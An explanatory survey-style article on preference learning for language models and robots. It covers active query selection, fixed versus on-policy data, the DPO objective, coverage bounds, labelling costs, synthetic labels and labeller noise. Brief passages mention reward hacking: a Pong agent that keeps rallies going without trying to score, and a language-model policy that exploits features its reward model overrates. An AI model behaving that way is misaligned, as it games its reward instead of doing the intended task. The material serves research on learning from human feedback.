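In the experiments on the Anthropic data, a small Gemma model turned each response into a list of numbers, and the system learned only how to weight them. It received labels in batches of 50, and the researchers repeated each experiment 50 times. Rewards learned with the new selection rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those learned with random selection or four other active methods. The researchers also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of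 1,000 new prompts. Two independent reward models rated the new rule's picks higher on average than those of every alternative, though some differences were within the margin of error.

A test with artificial data also shows how active selection can do worse than random selection. The pool contained 60 easy pairs that differed in many ways and 40 hard pairs that varied along nearly the same direction. A standard rule, which always selects the pair closest to a tie, used its labels on the hard pairs, and these gave little information about the rest. The rule led to far fewer confidently decided pairs than every other method, including random selection.

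The human labels in the Anthropic dataset already existed when the experiments began. The system could choose which labels to reveal, but it couldn't ask anyone a new question, and the experiments did not measure how long each answer took. The researchers did not train a policy either, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

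## How does it differ from training on a fixed preference dataset?

Li and Yan (2025) say in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that most systems for training language models on human preferences learn from a fixed preference dataset, such as Anthropic's.

A policy trained on a fixed dataset can learn which of the stored responses people prefer, and anything that generalises from those preferences. But the dataset can't correct bad behaviour that first appears during training, as with the Pong agent that kept rallies going and never tried to score. How much this matters depends on coverage, meaning how well the stored behaviour represents that of the desired policy. If every stored summary contains factual errors, a model may learn from the labels which errors are worse, but the labels contain little information about what people would think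 of an accurate summary.

### The regularised objective and DPO

Since a reward model is only reliable near its training data, developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used such a penalty partly for this reason and partly to keep the text coherent. The policy then maximises:

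J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the starting policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the responses that the new policy π produces. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The temperature β sets the strength of the penalty.

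This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. π* is the best policy because the objective can be rewritten as β E[log Z(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting policy gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and B's reward is higher by 1. With β at 0.5, the solution multiplies B's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.45. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and B's probability exceeds 0.999. A response that the starting policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

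DPO, which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, uses this solution in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, rearranged the solution to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is DPO's implicit reward. Both responses in a preference query answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for one label:

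−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

σ is the logistic function, y_w is the response that the person preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss can be calculated from stored pairs alone, so the policy doesn't have to generate any responses during training.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. Suppose both start at 0.1. Training could raise the preferred one to 0.2 and lower the other to 0.05, or it could lower them to 0.04 and 0.01. The ratio is 4 in both cases, so the loss is the same. But in the second case, a probability of 0.15 has moved to responses that nobody compared, and the loss doesn't depend on how good those responses are. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that DPO's labels determine the reward only within the labelled pairs.

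Using DPO is a separate choice from using fixed data, though people often treat them as the same thing. A developer can fit a reward model to fixed labels and use it to score the policy's new responses. DPO can also train on fresh pairs from the current policy, as it did in Oh and colleagues' experiments. A program, often a reward model, usually labels those fresh pairs.

### How fresh labels improve coverage

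Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how many labels DPO needs with fixed and with fresh data. Their measure of coverage compares how much the features of responses vary under two policies. If V(π) is the covariance matrix of the features in policy π's responses, the coefficient C is the smallest number for which:

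V(target policy) ≤ C · V(sampling policy)

The inequality must hold for every combination of features. A high C means poor coverage. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses cites a source, while half of the target policy's responses do. The variance of a yes-or-no feature is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 for the starting policy and 0.25 for the target, so C is at least 250.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

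- People answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights that define the target policy lie within a distance R of the starting policy's.
- The target policy's responses vary in every feature.
- Coverage improves fairly smoothly as a policy approaches the target.
- The true rewards stay within a limited range.

Let ε be the acceptable distance between the learned weights and the target policy's, and let C be the worst coverage of any policy within R of the target. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, a fixed dataset from the starting policy can require at least C/ε² labels. With fresh labels in every round, DPO needs at most the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε² labels.

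With C at 1,000 and ε at 0.01, the fixed dataset needs 10 million labels, about 80 times the on-policy requirement when R is 3.5. R can't be smaller than that, because Kim and colleagues show that C is never more than e^(2R). At 3.5, the second term of the on-policy requirement, R²/ε², is about 120,000. If R were 1, that term would be 10,000 and the coverage part about 4,600. Counting only the coverage part would put the reduction at about 2,000 times.

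Training on comparisons of the current policy's responses takes fewer labels because the labels become more informative as training goes on. The first batch moves the policy closer to the target. The policy's responses then show the target's features more often, so the second batch contains more useful comparisons. Each round reduces the remaining distance by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically. If all the labels are on the starting policy's responses, later labels are as uninformative as the first ones.

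This works only if the number of labels in the first batch is at least proportional to C. In the example with cited sources, a batch of 100 pairs has an 82 per cent chance of containing no citations. The policy would then get no training signal in favour of citations and might even produce them less often, so the next batch would be no more likely to contain any. With 1,000 pairs, the chance of missing them falls to 14 per cent. Under a slightly stronger condition on coverage, the batches can shrink as the policy improves, with one large final batch for precision.

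The figure for fixed data describes a worst case, in which the starting policy is especially unsuited to revealing the target. If the stored responses came from another source, the calculation would use their coverage instead of the starting policy's, so a varied dataset could need far fewer labels than the theorem's figure.

Kim and colleagues also trained language models with reward models as labellers. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO with fresh pairs improved over all five rounds, while DPO that reused the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then got worse. These results average five runs, but the fresh-pair version also received five times as many labels. In a test on general chat, the starting model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32 per cent. Three passes of fixed-data DPO raised this to 41 per cent, and three rounds with fresh pairs raised it to 45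 per cent. The fresh-pair model was at 40 per cent after the first round, so its advantage appeared only later. The fixed-data model stayed slightly ahead, by more than one percentage point, on two of the six standard benchmarks.

### Bonuses for exploration

In the worst case, C grows exponentially with R, so even the first batch may be too large to label. An exploration bonus, a term added to the objective to favour responses whose reward is still uncertain, is meant to reduce the amount of labelling needed. But a comparison settles only the difference in reward between its two responses, which may not be the difference that matters.

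Li and Yan illustrate this with three possible responses, where A has a reward of 1 and B and C have a reward of 0. An earlier algorithm, VPO, gives a bonus for uncertainty about how a response compares with a fixed mixture of responses, which in this example is mostly A. If A doesn't appear in the first comparison, the rewards of B and C relative to A remain uncertain, so the bonus favours B and C. But VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it keeps comparing B with C, which gives no information about A. Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16 per cent probability, the policy stays poor for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range divided by β. For a range of 1 and a β of 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

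Taking one of the two responses from the starting policy can also fail. If that policy is poor, the newer response wins almost every time, so comparisons barely distinguish the best possible response from a decent one. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the policy before it, so the standard of comparison rises during training. The number of labels needed then grows only polynomially with the parameters of the problem, although the proof covers a single prompt with a limited list of responses. Chen and colleagues' method for avoiding exponential growth also replaces its comparison policy at intervals.

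Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on what people have already compared. For a pair whose features differ by ψ, the uncertainty is:

b = c √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

V is the sum of ψψᵀ over all past comparisons, plus a small constant, and c sets the size of the bonus. If V is 100 for one feature and 4 for another, a pair that differs by one unit gets a bonus of 0.1c if the difference is in the first feature and 0.5c if it is in the second. The features come from the last layer of a frozen language model. Bonuses calculated from the current policy's responses shrink for good behaviour that the policy has wrongly stopped trying, and this method addresses that weakness. It outperformed several earlier methods across benchmarks.

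### The first comparisons with language models

In an early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared fixed and fresh human labels using a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. People chose the best of four responses. With fixed labels, all the responses came from the original model. With fresh labels, people kept labelling the current policy's responses, and the system refitted the reward model 19 times during training.

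For continuing a story in a positive or descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough, and people liked the version trained on fresh labels about as much as the one trained on a fixed dataset. For summarising, with 60,000 labels each, they preferred the version with fresh labels 64 per cent of the time on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71 per cent) and 65 per cent on news articles. A simple style may need little information about new behaviour because it can go wrong in far fewer ways than a summary. But differences between training runs could account for much of this gap. A model trained on 60,000 fresh labels beat one trained on 30,000 in only 40 per cent of the Reddit comparisons, although doubling the labels should not make a model worse.

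Collecting fresh labels throughout training was also difficult. A fault in the labelling, the reward model or the policy could stop the whole process, and the researchers often had to switch back to fixed data to find the cause. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. They recommended working in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar arrangement, updating the reward models and policies about once a week with new human labels.

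Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated the effect of fresh responses from that of new human information. They used four public datasets on summarising, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair and later judged the results. One policy trained directly on these pairs, while the other trained on fresh pairs of its own responses, labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same fixed data. Both policies used the same loss, IPO, which is a relative of DPO.

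The policy trained on fresh responses reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it usually did better at the same distance from the starting policy. The fixed-data policy was tried with many training settings and the other with only one, so uneven tuning can't explain the result. The original judge provided no new judgments, so a policy can evidently learn more from the same labels by training on its own responses.

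Tang and colleagues then saved all the fresh pairs and trained new policies on them in random order. Although coverage was identical, performance barely improved over the original fixed data, except on the chat dataset, where most of the gap closed. Pairs that resembled the starting policy's responses helped, but pairs generated by the strong final policy didn't help much. So it seems to matter that the pairs match what the policy is producing when it trains on them. Kim and colleagues' theory can't account for this, because it assumes that each round finds the best policy for its data, which doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. A neural network trained for a limited number of steps isn't guaranteed to find that policy.

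The researchers also used the policies' implicit rewards to predict which response in each stored pair was preferred. Policies trained on fixed data were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Those trained on fresh responses wrote better responses, even though their predictions were right less than half the time. In all the experiments, the preferred stored responses became less likely during training, as in the example where the two probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.01.

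### Where the remaining gap comes from

He and colleagues found a similar split between judging responses and writing them on the Anthropic dataset. As DPO moved the policy away from its starting point, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while its win rate against the starting policy peaked and then fell. A developer who used held-out accuracy to decide when to stop would stop too late. They also trained a second policy on its own responses, scored by a reward model fitted to the fixed labels. Its reward and win rate rose together over the range tested. But when both policies were still close to the starting point, the DPO policy had the higher win rate.

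He and colleagues explain this by the weaknesses of each method. DPO uses people's real answers but only about old responses, whereas the second method trains on current responses with scores that may be wrong. Their own method, Ultra-DPO, combines the two by adding a term to the DPO objective for responses that the current policy generates:

λ E[ β₁ log(π/π_ref) − β₂ log(π/π_ref) ]

The first part of the term is DPO's implicit reward, which the algorithm treats as a fixed score when it updates the policy. The second part is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Ultra-DPO did better than DPO, several methods with a separate reward model, and methods that label fresh pairs. Ultra-DPO needs no new human answers, but it can't learn anything new about what people want. If β₁ is larger than β₂, the term further raises the probability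 of responses that have already become more likely, including any that DPO has promoted by mistake. The human labels limit this only for behaviour similar to the stored pairs.

A second explanation for the gap involves the reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared DPO on fixed pairs with an iterative version, starting from the same simulated labels. The iterative version first fitted a separate preference model to the labels. Then, in each of three rounds, the policy generated several responses to each prompt, the preference model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair.

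The separate reward model predicted the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 responses. The researchers think this is because the separate model is much less able to fit noise. It uses a single layer to convert the network's internal representation of a response into a score, while the implicit reward depends on the probability of every word. When the researchers flipped labels at random, only the implicit model could memorise them.

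They then used the separate model to train the fixed-data policy, without generating any new responses. Their method, DP3O, keeps the stored pairs but replaces each one-sided label with a weighted average of the label and the model's predicted probability. If the model gives the preferred response a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the label and prediction are weighted equally, the training target is 0.85. DPO's target is 1 even when the two responses are nearly equal.

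| Method | Win rate | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped | Win rate, 45% flipped | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O on fixed pairs | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

The win rates average two comparisons, one with the starting policy and one with the preferred responses in the dataset. With correct labels, DP3O closed about half of the gap with the iterative method, so about half of that method's advantage didn't depend on fresh responses. The difference in labels doesn't fully explain Tang and colleagues' results. Their shuffled pairs had the same labels from the same separate model as their fresh pairs, and a gap remained on most datasets.

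Fresh responses can also make things worse, as the results with flipped labels show. With 45 per cent of the labels flipped, the preference model has learned very little, yet the iterative method treats its choices as certain and trains on them for three rounds. *CroCo* (2026) describes a similar problem with an external reward model. DPO on fixed pairs improved by about 0.6 over the baseline and held that gain, while DPO with fresh pairs stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit features that the reward model overrated. People labelling the fresh responses could correct such errors, but here the same reward model labelled every round.

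### When fixed data is the better choice

Fixed data makes experiments easier to repeat. Two research groups can train on the same labels, so a difference in their results can't come from one group's labellers being more careful. A developer can also rerun training with different settings without collecting more labels, and training never has to wait for an answer. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which trains a model to reply to customers' online reviews, uses stored reviews and replies because feedback from live users would be expensive. It also relaxes the usual constraint that keeps a policy close to stored data, since many of the stored replies are not very good.

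For robots, making new recordings can be the main burden, because every trial takes time, wears out parts and may need someone to reset the scene. An unfinished policy can also damage something, whereas training on old recordings doesn't require it to act. The finished policy still needs testing, because it may make mistakes that don't appear in the recordings.

Even when the recordings are fixed, the labels need not be. A system can start with thousands of unlabelled trajectories and choose which pairs to show people. OPRL, introduced by Shin and colleagues in 2023, chooses pairs using the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models. It then uses the learned reward to score all the recordings and trains a policy on them without any further trials.

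Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, object that ensemble disagreement can waste questions on behaviour that no good policy would show. Their system trains a value function for each reward model, which estimates how much future reward to expect, and picks the two trajectories that maximise:

| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

Suppose two of the value functions, V₁ and V₂, are applied to trajectories A and B. If V₁ gives A a value of 8 and B a value of 3, while V₂ gives them 2 and 7, the score is 10, and an answer would help decide which trajectory is better. If V₁ gives them 8 and 7 and V₂ gives them 2 and 1, the score is zero because both value A at 1 more than B, even though their values for each trajectory are far apart. OPRIDE also gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most, so that the policy isn't optimized for rewards that may be errors.

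With only ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 30.4 for OPRL. In a test on seven tasks, the researchers changed only how the system chose pairs, keeping the treatment of future rewards the same. The average was 58 with random pairs, 57 with ensemble disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Choosing the questions clearly helped here, although two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for nearly two-thirds of the gain over random selection.

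Some of the performance comes from the recordings rather than the labels. When Yang and colleagues gave every step a reward of zero, the policy still scored 57.5 on a pushing task, almost as much as OPRIDE's 59.1. Algorithms that train on recordings tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which works well if that behaviour is good. The labels made a large difference on the sweeping task, where the policy scored 29 with zero reward and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

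The theory behind OPRIDE also separates these two sources of error. One part of its bound shrinks as people answer more queries. The other part depends on the number and coverage of the recordings, and more labels can't reduce it. For example, if no recording shows a robot opening a drawer, asking more questions about the existing recordings won't teach the robot to open one.

### Adding fresh queries to fixed data

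Many developers already have a fixed dataset and can collect a few new labels. *LIONs* (2024) started with a model that DPO had trained on 10,000 fixed pairs, then added 10,000 fresh pairs labelled by a reward model. The resulting model did about as well as one trained with DPO on 100,000 fixed pairs. This suggests that after some initial training, fresh pairs are worth more than additional fixed ones, but there was little to gain, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 fixed pairs had raised the score on a chat benchmark only from 12.7 to 14.9.

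Old labels can also guide the choice of new questions. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, describes an algorithm that starts with a fixed dataset, which may be biased or come from a person who judges poorly. The algorithm keeps probability distributions over possible reward models and over how the environment behaves. It uses random draws from these distributions to decide what to try next, so exploration concentrates on what is still uncertain after the old labels. The method outperformed existing ones in simulations and on image generation. It aims to find the best policy by the end, so it isn't penalised for poor behaviour along the way.

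Kim and colleagues propose a different mixture, in which half of the responses in each round come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. They design the fixed half so that its responses vary as usefully as possible in every combination of features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels is proportional to dR²/ε², where d is the number of features, regardless of the starting policy's coverage. Computing the fixed distribution requires going through every possible prompt and response, which isn't practical for a language model, and their experiments with language models don't test it.

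This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that queries about old behaviour made simulated robots learn less well, because Kim and colleagues choose the fixed half for its variety. Unlike a replay buffer, it can include good behaviour that the agent has never tried.

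## What does the feedback cost?

A developer who wants fresh labels has to recruit, train and pay people, wait for their answers, and pay for the computing that produces behaviour to judge. In 2017 these costs were small. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, at three to five seconds per query. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per label. Training an Atari agent for a day on a rented machine cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as the labels.

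The $36 covers only the answers. Contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it, and the researchers had to write instructions for every task and schedule the work.

### What an answer costs now

Long texts take much longer to judge than video clips. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people compared long answers to difficult questions about documents. They took 419 seconds per comparison on average, about 100 times as long as people took with video clips in 2017. Shorter or easier pairs take less time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models for language models, each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months.

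Expert judgement costs far more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026, ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a higher rate for a civil rights attorney. These jobs include writing and grading as well as comparing. At 419 seconds each, 5,000 comparisons would take 582 hours and cost about $14,000 at $24 an hour or $175,000 at $300. For this kind of work, needing fewer labels is worth much more than it was in 2017.

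With a physical robot, carrying out the behaviour may take longer than judging it. Park and Collins allowed two minutes for each trial of an assistive device, no matter how quickly the wearer could say which setting felt better.

### Choosing the length of a clip

Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which answering time was roughly proportional to length. A simple example shows why this makes sense. Suppose a person needs three seconds to compare two clips of up to 1.5 seconds each, and proportionally more time for longer clips, and that doubling the length makes an answer 1.5 times as informative. Lengthening the clips from 0.75 to 1.5 seconds then gives 50 per cent more information in the same three seconds. Lengthening them again to 3 seconds adds another 50 per cent but doubles the answering time, so the person provides a quarter less information per second.

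The best clip length depends on how long people need to understand what is happening. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

### Labels that nobody can buy in advance

The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook names two main challenges of preference data: the cost and complexity of collecting it, and the need to collect it on the current model's own responses. The second adds to the first because developers can't order on-policy labels all at once from the cheapest supplier, as they can for a fixed dataset. The behaviour to be labelled doesn't exist until earlier labels have trained the policy.

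Labellers have to be available at the right times throughout training. The 2017 contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, and sometimes the server ran out of clips and they had to wait. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule, progress on the Hopper task became irregular. Labels also become less useful as the policy changes. The Atari system fitted its reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500 labels it no longer used the first 2,500.

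Updating the models very frequently would require many human labellers. The online algorithms of Asghari and colleagues update after every 64 labels, which is easy with a simulated labeller that answers immediately. If each answer took a person 419 seconds, 64 people working around the clock would need about 36 hours to provide 20,000 labels, and they would sit idle during each update.

### A few large rounds or many small ones

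Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels and has a team that produces 2,500 a week, so labelling takes 28 days in total. If each round needs two more days for retraining the models, generating new responses and checking them, K equal rounds take 28 + 2K days, and 1/K of the labels are for responses from the starting policy.

The amount of training can also grow. Asghari and colleagues' periodic method retrains on all the labels so far in every round. If N labels are split evenly over K rounds, the first round's labels go through training K times and the last round's only once, for a total of N(K + 1)/2 label passes.

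| Rounds | Labels per round | Share about the starting policy | Label passes in training | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 25% | 25,000 | 36 |
| 20 | 500 | 5% | 105,000 | 68 |
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 505,000 | 228 |

Going from one round to four means that three-quarters of the labels are collected on newer policies' responses, and it adds only six days. Going from four rounds to 20 does the same for another fifth of the labels but adds 32 days. Very small rounds may also contain too few useful comparisons. In the earlier example, a batch of 100 pairs probably included no response that cited a source.

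Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods improve performance but require too much computation, so their online algorithms update the existing models after each batch instead of retraining them from scratch. People can also label while the policy keeps training, as in the 2017 work, which shortens the delay between rounds but means their answers concern a slightly older policy.

### Getting more from each answer

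Some methods add training examples without asking more questions. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward model answer some queries itself. Their system takes unlabelled pairs from PEBBLE's replay buffer and predicts which clip a person would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold τ, set at 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task, the system uses the prediction as a pseudo-label. The reward model then minimises:

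(loss on human labels) + λ × (loss on pseudo-labels with probability above τ)

λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels and was 1 in the experiments. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.99 means that one clip's total reward is at least 4.6 higher than the other's.

SURF also trains on shorter segments cropped from the clips, as QPA later did. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF used 400 labels to match the results of training on the true reward, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500. On a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved the results on their own, and using both worked best. These results are averages over five runs with a simulated labeller.

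A pseudo-label contains no new information about what people want, so it can strengthen a mistake. If the reward model in the Pong example scored a rally 5 points above a winning shot, SURF would train on that preference as a label. Raising the threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. On the walking task, a threshold of 0.95 gave worse results than the higher ones. Cropping can make a label wrong if it removes the reason for the person's choice, such as the landing at the end of a backflip.

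CH-Wang and colleagues instead collected more feedback on each pair of responses once annotators had read it. The annotators marked passages they liked or disliked, explained why, and then chose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version formed a training pair with the previous one, so an average comparison yielded about ten training pairs instead of one.

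In human evaluations, the model trained on these rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on plain comparisons. When the researchers used only as many rewritten pairs as plain comparisons, the rating was still 1620, so most of the gain came from the kind of pair rather than the number. But nobody checked that each rewrite was an improvement, and training on the step-by-step edits with standard DPO sometimes failed badly.

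A label budget can also cover several tasks. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes using about as many comparisons on a varied set of training tasks as earlier methods used on one. The resulting policy can then adapt to a new task with a few more comparisons. This is worthwhile only if there are more tasks to come and the training tasks prepare the policy for them.

### Spending less on robots and computing

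A learned model of the environment reduces the time a robot spends producing clips. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, people are shown simulated plans that the agent already produces in its ordinary planning, so the plans need no extra movement and little extra computing. However, training the environment model may take a lot of data.

The method can also produce rankings without a person. It trains a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, which may be imperfect. It then runs this policy in the environment model with different amounts of randomness and ranks the runs with less randomness higher. This assumes that random actions make the demonstrated behaviour worse. When people judge the simulated plans, they are judging the model's predictions, and the real robot may move differently.

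For language models, much of the computing goes into generating responses. Asghari and colleagues' online algorithms generate 32 responses for every label, including responses to unlabelled prompts. Their offline method generates only about four, two for the labeller and two for training the policy. But the online algorithms need only a tenth as many labels, so they generate fewer responses in total, 640,000 for 20,000 labels compared with 800,000 for 200,000 labels offline.

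When a reward model provides the labels, generating responses can take more compute than labelling them, and several methods try to avoid generating responses that will barely improve the policy. An early one, *OPTune* (2024), generates new responses only for the prompts whose current responses have the lowest reward scores. It can therefore miss a bad response that the reward model overrates, the kind of error new queries are meant to find.

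DOTA, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, chooses prompts by how much they are likely to change the policy. Training on a pair of responses barely affects a policy that already strongly favours the preferred one, but the gradient, and so the update, is larger when the policy favours the other. Calculating the gradient's size exactly would require running both the current policy and the frozen reference model. The researchers show that the reference model makes little difference as long as the two stay close, so they estimate the size from the current policy's probabilities alone and call this estimate preference perplexity.

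Earlier selection methods generated responses to every prompt and then discarded most of the pairs, which saved only training time. DOTA generates responses for only a small subset of prompts, which cut total computing by a factor of three on three language models without making training less effective. The policy learns nothing directly from the prompts that DOTA skips, so the savings depend on the quality of the estimate. A wrong label can also produce a large gradient, because a good policy will favour the response that the label marks as worse. The labels came from a reward model, so the threefold saving is in computing, not people's time.

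Another option is to update old data. In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues paraphrase stored responses to look more like the current model's output. This avoids collecting new labels, but it assumes that the paraphrase doesn't change which response is better, and it can't show people anything the model has newly learned to do.

### Labels from other models

A language model can label behaviour at any hour, which removes most of the delay in on-policy labelling. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports timings for a system in which a language model annotates an agent's trajectories during training, though the model doesn't compare pairs. A training step took a little over 500 seconds, about three-quarters of which was the agent's generation. But when the online service that ran the annotator was congested, a step took 1,259 seconds.

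*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its workers. Pairs that language models both wrote and labelled cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Qwen-3-32B labelled each synthetic pair by majority vote over 32 judgements, with the responses in random order.

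The researchers trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data, but its results stopped improving after a few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness. None of the three did so on summaries, where Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59 per cent with human data and 72 per cent with synthetic data. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than using the better one alone.

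Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged these results, so Banerjee and colleagues compared its judgements with those of two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one person 72 per cent of the time and with the other 76 per cent, while the two people agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, the judge's agreement with them was 78 and 66 per cent, and their agreement with each other was 60 per cent. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, although with only 50 comparisons each percentage has a standard error of about six or seven points.

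This check doesn't cover Qwen-3-32B, which provided the training labels. On average, 92 per cent of its votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, but consistent votes can still differ from people's. The synthetic pairs also contained different prompts and responses, and the models trained on the preferred responses before DPO, so some of the advantage could come from better responses. The same money would also buy about two to 13 times as many human labels at the 10 to 70 cents per pair reported for *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

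## How do people's answers mislead the reward model?

How much a wrong label misleads the reward model depends on the kind of error. Random errors, such as pressing the wrong key, tend to cancel out because they favour no particular behaviour, while a bias pushes many answers in the same direction.

Suppose people pick the worse of two clips 20 per cent of the time by accident. The majority of three people is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine people only 2 per cent. Now suppose the worse clip looks better from the camera's angle, so 60 per cent of people pick it. The majority of nine people is then wrong 73 per cent of the time, and the majority of 99 people 98 per cent. Systems seldom show the same pair to many people, but a reward model averages over similar pairs in much the same way.

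Random errors shrink the differences in reward that the model learns, and collecting more labels does not correct this. If people would choose the better clip 95 per cent of the time but press the wrong key in one answer out of ten, they choose it 86 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a difference of 1.8 between the clips' total rewards instead of 2.9. The better clip still ranks higher, and a designer who knows the error rate can correct the scale, as Christiano and colleagues tried to do by assuming that 10 per cent of answers were random.

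### Simulated labellers with human failings

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues started with a simulated labeller that always picks the clip with the higher true total reward, then introduced one kind of flaw at a time.

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Picks at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true totals |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
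| Short-sighted | Gives each step nine-tenths of the weight of the step after it |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if both clips' totals are below a threshold |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |

The threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length, so it rises as the agent improves.

Wrong answers did the most harm. Both PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and indifferent labellers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Declaring ties probably helped on the four-legged robot because a tie trains the reward model to give two nearly equal clips similar totals. A forced choice between them trains it to score the better clip higher, even though the difference hardly matters.

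More labels would eventually cancel out the mistaken labeller's errors, but these agents had a limited number of labels, and a policy that follows a wrong reward early on may have trouble recovering. A neural network can also memorise individual wrong labels. Lee and colleagues tried softening every label by training towards 0.95 instead of 1, much as the 2017 system allowed for random answers. This barely helped on a two-legged walking task with 500 labels from the mistaken labeller.

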